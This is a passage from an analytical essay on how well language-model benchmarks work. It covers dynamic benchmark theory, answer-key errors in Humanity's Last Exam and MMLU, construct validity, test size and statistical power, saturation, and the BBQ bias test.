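Bowman and Dahl's discussion inspired *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, in which Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt asked whether a dynamic benchmark leads researchers to build better and better models. They set aside whether it ranks those models fairly.

They analysed an idealised process in which researchers can always train a model that is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of the current dataset. Annotators then find all of the model's mistakes on the cases that matter. The next dataset mixes the original data with the mistakes of every model so far, and researchers train a new model on it. At the end, the models vote on each answer. The main version assumes that a perfect model exists, so zero error is possible in principle.

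Suppose that ε = 0.1, the data is mixed equally, and the original data represents all the cases of interest. The first model is wrong on up to 10% of cases, and its mistakes make up half of the second dataset. Since the second model is wrong on at most 10% of that dataset, it can repeat at most 20% of the first model's mistakes, so both models are wrong on at most 2% of all cases. A third model learns from the mistakes of both. A majority vote of the three models fails only where at least two are wrong, and Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved that the share of such cases is of order ε². If constants are ignored, three rounds cut the error from 10% to 1%, but the same reasoning with constants included guarantees only a cut to about 6%.

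More rounds bring no further guarantee. By the tenth model, the dataset has ten equal parts, so a model with 10% error could get one entire part wrong and lose all the improvement from an earlier round. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved that in some cases the error will never fall below ε²/8, or about 0.1% when ε is 10%, regardless of the number of rounds or how researchers weight the data and the votes. They also simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and SNLI, using only examples that an initial model had labelled correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. The average error levelled off above zero on both.

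This limits what anyone can guarantee, but it does not mean that every dynamic benchmark stalls after three rounds. Wallace and colleagues' gains in later rounds are consistent with this limit, particularly because they trained one model on all the data instead of taking a vote among models.

A more elaborate design guarantees a lower error, of order ε³, or 0.1% in the example if constants are again ignored. Researchers run the three-round process three times, starting each new run from data that includes the mistakes of the earlier runs, and combine the three results by majority vote. This takes nine rounds of model building, and Shirali, Abebe and Hardt doubted that still deeper versions would be practical.

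The most worrying result for test builders is that adversarial collection can concentrate wrong labels. Suppose that 20% of a set of yes-or-no items have random labels, and a model answers all the others correctly. It will still miss about half of the random ones, and those will be the only errors that annotators can find. The next round will then concentrate on items from which a model can learn nothing useful. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved that when the share of random labels is larger than ε, such items can come to make up a substantial part of the dataset. AFLite tends to select disputed examples, which looks like the same problem. Strict checking should help. Wallace and colleagues, for example, discarded any sentence on which fewer than four in five checkers agreed.

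### Humanity's Last Exam

Careful checking is much harder when few people can answer the questions. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. The University of Sydney (2026) gave the example of a question about how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports.

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) screened questions against leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that passed, and expert review reduced these to 2,500. Reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take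 more than five minutes.

Screening of this kind easily lets through questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that gives the right answer appears to have failed. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and the models appeared to fail on all of them, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers.

FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

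In the organisers' own checks, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, so part of the gap between the two audits comes from their counting rules. The organisers also offered rewards for finding errors and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. These were sensible responses, but they came after companies had begun to advertise their scores.

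In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, confirming 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores, so more than 668 questions originally had correct answers. Many of the uncertain questions were in fields where the reviewers could not find a reliable way to check them.

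The corrections raised scores considerably. In the main comparison, published in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the seven models on the text-only questions, rising from 40.4% on the original exam to 48.2% on the corrected one. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39.0% to 46.8%, and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the problem or the answer, the models gained 30 to 40 points. Some of that gain may be spurious, because the checkers used leading models' answers as one source of evidence, which could have tilted the corrections towards answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were in the comparison.

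The exam therefore supports the prediction about bad labels, although nobody has audited the questions that the screening rejected. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how many of the errors are due to the screening and how many to brief reviews and very difficult material.

Correcting the exam did not change the ranking of the seven models on the full set, so the errors seem to have lowered every model's score by similar amounts. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first, but those questions are a selected part of the test.

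The 2026 scores don't show whether the exam was unfair to the models that screened it, because none of those seven models took part in the screening. At launch, all of the screening models scored below 10%, which was inevitable because the organisers had removed most of the questions they could answer. But DeepSeek's R1, which wasn't used in the screening, also scored below 10% on the text questions. The exam was evidently hard for other strong models too, and any penalty for having been used in the screening was far smaller than in the example of two models with independent errors.

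## What reviews and audits of benchmarks show about the four criteria

Bowman and Dahl defended fixed test sets, and most new benchmarks still use them. For *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) had a language model classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for large language models. About 95% of the papers from the first eight months of 2026 used a fixed collection of questions or tasks, much the same share as two years earlier. Over the same period, the share of papers in which a model acts and gets feedback rose from 9.5% to 28.2%. Wang did not measure how accurate the classifications were, but even with modest errors, a large majority of the papers would still use fixed collections.

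Fixed tests are also easy to share and rerun, so their use does not mean that Bowman and Dahl persuaded anyone. Reviews and audits can show how well current benchmarks meet the four criteria, but not that the 2021 paper affected how well they do.

### Evidence of validity

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, and cited Bowman and Dahl when defining the term. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not fit, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what the builders wanted to measure, where they got their items, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

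Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. A paper counted even if the benchmark's builders only suggested that their design captured what users want better than earlier tests did. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, as with "harmlessness". This supports Subramonian and colleagues' objection that researchers often disagree about what the task is.

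Bowman and Dahl also wanted test examples to cover the full range of the task, but many benchmark builders use data that is already available. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on readily accessible datasets, and 42.6% reused at least some data from earlier benchmarks. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle larger ones. Bowman and Dahl also suggested that a real gain should carry over to other valid tests. Checking this requires comparing benchmarks, but only 35.2% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared their benchmark with others for a similar ability.

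These percentages are fairly rough. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also ends in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without a conference paper.

The same benchmark can also be valid for one claim and not for another. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider a model that does well on International Math Olympiad problems in *Measurement to Meaning*. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Bowman and Dahl's validity criterion still works, but only if the benchmark's builder first states which claim the score should support.

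Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions in GPQA, a science test that Bowman helped create in 2023. He and Dahl had recommended a different approach. They expected progress to come mostly from better use of non-experts, since most of the tasks they discussed required only fluency in the language. GPQA departs from their advice less than it appears to, because they were worried about language researchers writing tests for their own field, and fluency alone is not enough to write a graduate-level chemistry question.

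*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports human results on GPQA. Skilled non-experts got 34% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, after spending an average of over 30 minutes on each with full use of the web. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting problems they spotted afterwards. A popular subset, GPQA Diamond, contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way is close to Bowman's later suggestion of using unqualified people as the adversary.

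GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the top five models on the Diamond set, with scores from 82.9% for GLM 4.6 to 87.7% for Grok 4. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher. These figures alone don't show that models have overtaken experts, because the experts' 65% is for the full set, while the Diamond set includes only questions that both expert checkers got right.

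### Errors in answer keys

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is one of the most widely used tests of language models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 100 questions from each subject with a team of 14 experts. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions. The answer key was wrong for 33% of the virology sample, and another 14% of the questions were unclear.

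Many of the errors were careless. In some chemistry questions, part of the question appeared as the first answer option and the last option was missing. The law questions assume American law but do not mention it. Bowman and Dahl were probably right that ordinary good practice could prevent most errors like these, but a test can become a standard even if it was made without such practice.

Gema and colleagues also reported that removing the faulty questions changed how models ranked, but their evidence for this is weak. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first, but the second ranking included only ten models, far fewer than the first. Among those ten, Llama had been eighth before the questions were removed. Only 43 virology questions remained, and the ten models all answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly (86% to 93%), a range too narrow to rank ten models.

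Faulty questions cannot explain some of the score changes. GPT-4's score on the human sexuality section fell from 91% to 43%. If both scores came from the same answers, about 84% of the questions would have to be faulty, but even in virology only 57% were. The two scores probably came from different runs, and something else may have gone wrong in one of them.

A newer audit found much less effect on rankings. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions and flagged 125. Most of the 612 had either divided the leading models or been missed by all twelve models in the study. Removing the flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points but changed the order only by breaking a tie between two DeepSeek models. Some flags may be mistaken, since they came from a language model rather than doctors. Still, the result matches the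 corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, which also raised scores without reordering the models on the full set. Wrong keys may therefore matter less for choosing between two models than for deciding whether either is accurate enough to use in a hospital.

Faulty questions can also provide evidence of memorisation. In MMLU's law and formal logic sections, some models matched the answer key on faulty questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. A model working out the answers should rarely agree with a wrong key, so Gema and colleagues suspected that the models had seen these questions in training.

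Checking every question by hand is slow, but statistics can help find suspicious ones, such as those that strong models tend to miss and weaker models get right. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the same family of methods as AdvScore and found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar success rate of up to 84% with a different statistic. Its examples include answer keys that treat percentage growth as linear. Land also found that builders copy errors from one benchmark into the next, which is worrying because so many benchmarks reuse old data.

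Such errors can now occur in judging as well as in answer keys. Language models judged answers in 40.3% of the 2026 papers that Wang classified, up from 25.8% in 2024, while the share using human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. Bowman and Dahl's annotation criterion is about labels, but careless judging can distort a benchmark's results as much as careless labeling.

### How large does a test need to be?

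Statistical power gets less attention than validity. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

When two models take the same test, the questions that both get right or both get wrong do not help to tell them apart. What matters is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, *d*, and the gap between their accuracies, *δ*. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is about:

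n = 7.85 × d ÷ δ²

Suppose one model scores 80% and another 81%, and exactly one of them is right on 5% of the questions. The test needs about 3,900 questions to detect the difference, in line with Bowman and Dahl's estimate of a few thousand. They also claim that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. That would be true if the share of questions that only one model gets right stayed the same, because the difference in scores is ten times smaller and the number of questions needed is inversely proportional to its square.

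But models with a tenth as many errors can differ on far fewer questions. At 98% and 98.1%, *d* cannot exceed 3.9%, even if the two models never miss the same question. If *d* shrinks in proportion to the errors, to 0.5%, the test needs about 39,000 questions, ten times as many. If the models' errors are independent, the number needed rises from about 25,000 to 300,000, a factor of twelve. Bowman and Dahl's claim of a hundredfold increase therefore looks too pessimistic. They cited a 2020 paper by Dallas Card and colleagues for it, but Card's method for comparing two models on the same test also takes into account how often the models agree.

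Bowman and Dahl's cost estimate allows one minute to write an example and 45 seconds for each of ten labels, at $15 an hour, and assumes that one example in ten is discarded. A set of 500,000 usable examples would then cost about $1.18 million, nearly nine-tenths of it for labels. On the same assumptions, 39,000 examples would cost about $93,000, and 300,000 about $710,000. These are rates for crowdworkers, and scientists like those who wrote GPQA's questions would charge much more.

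Bowman later accepted smaller tests, as long as they are hard. But smaller tests are worse at detecting small differences between models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 questions. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of them, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6.3 points. That is easily enough to separate GPT-4 from its successors, but the top five models from 2025 were all within 4.8 points of each other, too close for the test to separate reliably.

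Matching questions to each model's level can also make a small test more precise. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrowed the idea of an adaptive exam, in which students who do well get harder questions. They applied item response theory, the method behind AdvScore, to the results of 102 models, then gave each new model the most informative questions for its level.

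On MMLU, this way of selecting questions gave steadier and more valid results than random selection, with a fiftieth of the questions. Hofmann and colleagues measured validity by how well a result on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another test of the same ability, much as Bowman and Dahl had suggested. However, they tested six models at different stages of training, not the leading models of the day. Selecting questions cleverly also helps little once the best models answer almost all of them correctly.

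### Saturation

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks, mostly taken from the reports that developers publish with new models. They considered 29 highly saturated, meaning the scores no longer reliably separated the best models.

Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by an estimate of the gap's sampling error. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or above.

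The estimate of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate sampling error. To keep test size from dominating the index, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. They therefore treat MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, as if it had about 22. Its top five scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Counting all 500 problems would lower the index to 0.14 and move the benchmark from the "very high" category to "low".

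Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests were less saturated, and recommended them as one way to keep a benchmark useful. But part of this finding follows from the definition of saturation, because the formula includes test size. If a test were made four times as large and every score stayed the same, its saturation index would be squared, so a benchmark at 0.7 would drop to 0.49 and no longer count as highly saturated. A larger test does measure differences more precisely, but the correlation between size and saturation is not independent evidence of this.

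A high index also does not mean that models have mastered the task. LiveBench, whose builders regularly add new questions, had an index of 0.99 although its leading models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, which better models may end. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, had an index of 0.22. If the top scores are close to perfect and the benchmark is valid, saturation may be good news, because it means models have learned to do the task.

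Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Private test sets, which GLUE and SuperGLUE had relied on, made no detectable difference to saturation. However, the sample included only four or eight of them, depending on the version of the paper, and could easily have missed a real benefit. Keeping answers private can also prevent memorisation, even if scores still approach the maximum as models improve.

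The evidence on experts matters more for Bowman and Dahl, who wanted to bring them into data collection. The paper's abstract states that expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones. The main text concludes only that expert design may help, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were also older, and this caution seems right.

### Bias tests

Bowman and Dahl proposed running separate bias tests alongside the main one, and Bowman's group at New York University released such a test later in 2021. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, covers nine kinds of social bias, including race, religion, age and disability. A typical item mentions two people, such as a grandfather and his grandson, and asks which of them was bad with technology. In one version the text gives no clue, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. In another the text supplies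 the answer, which may fit the stereotype or contradict it. The test can therefore detect whether a model relies on stereotypes when the text gives no answer, and whether it still does so when the text contradicts them.

To calculate the bias score, researchers take the answers that name one of the two people, find the share that fits the stereotype, double it and subtract one. If 80% fit, the score is 0.6, and an even split gives zero. For the version without a clue, they multiply the result by the model's error rate. With the same 80% share, a model that wrongly named someone in 10% of these cases would score 0.06. BBQ was designed for the United States, and its nine categories do not include caste, Bowman and Dahl's example.

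Some leading developers publish BBQ results. The 2025 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 include them among the safety tests. This is an improvement on SuperGLUE, whose bias scores most papers left out, but bias tests are still much less prominent than capability tests. Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports and similar documents that major developers released between 2022 and November 2025, and none of the 60 benchmarks in their final sample mainly tests social bias. BBQ may have been excluded because they required each benchmark to have a public leaderboard with enough recent results. Without a leaderboard, though, a developer gains little by doing better on bias than its rivals.
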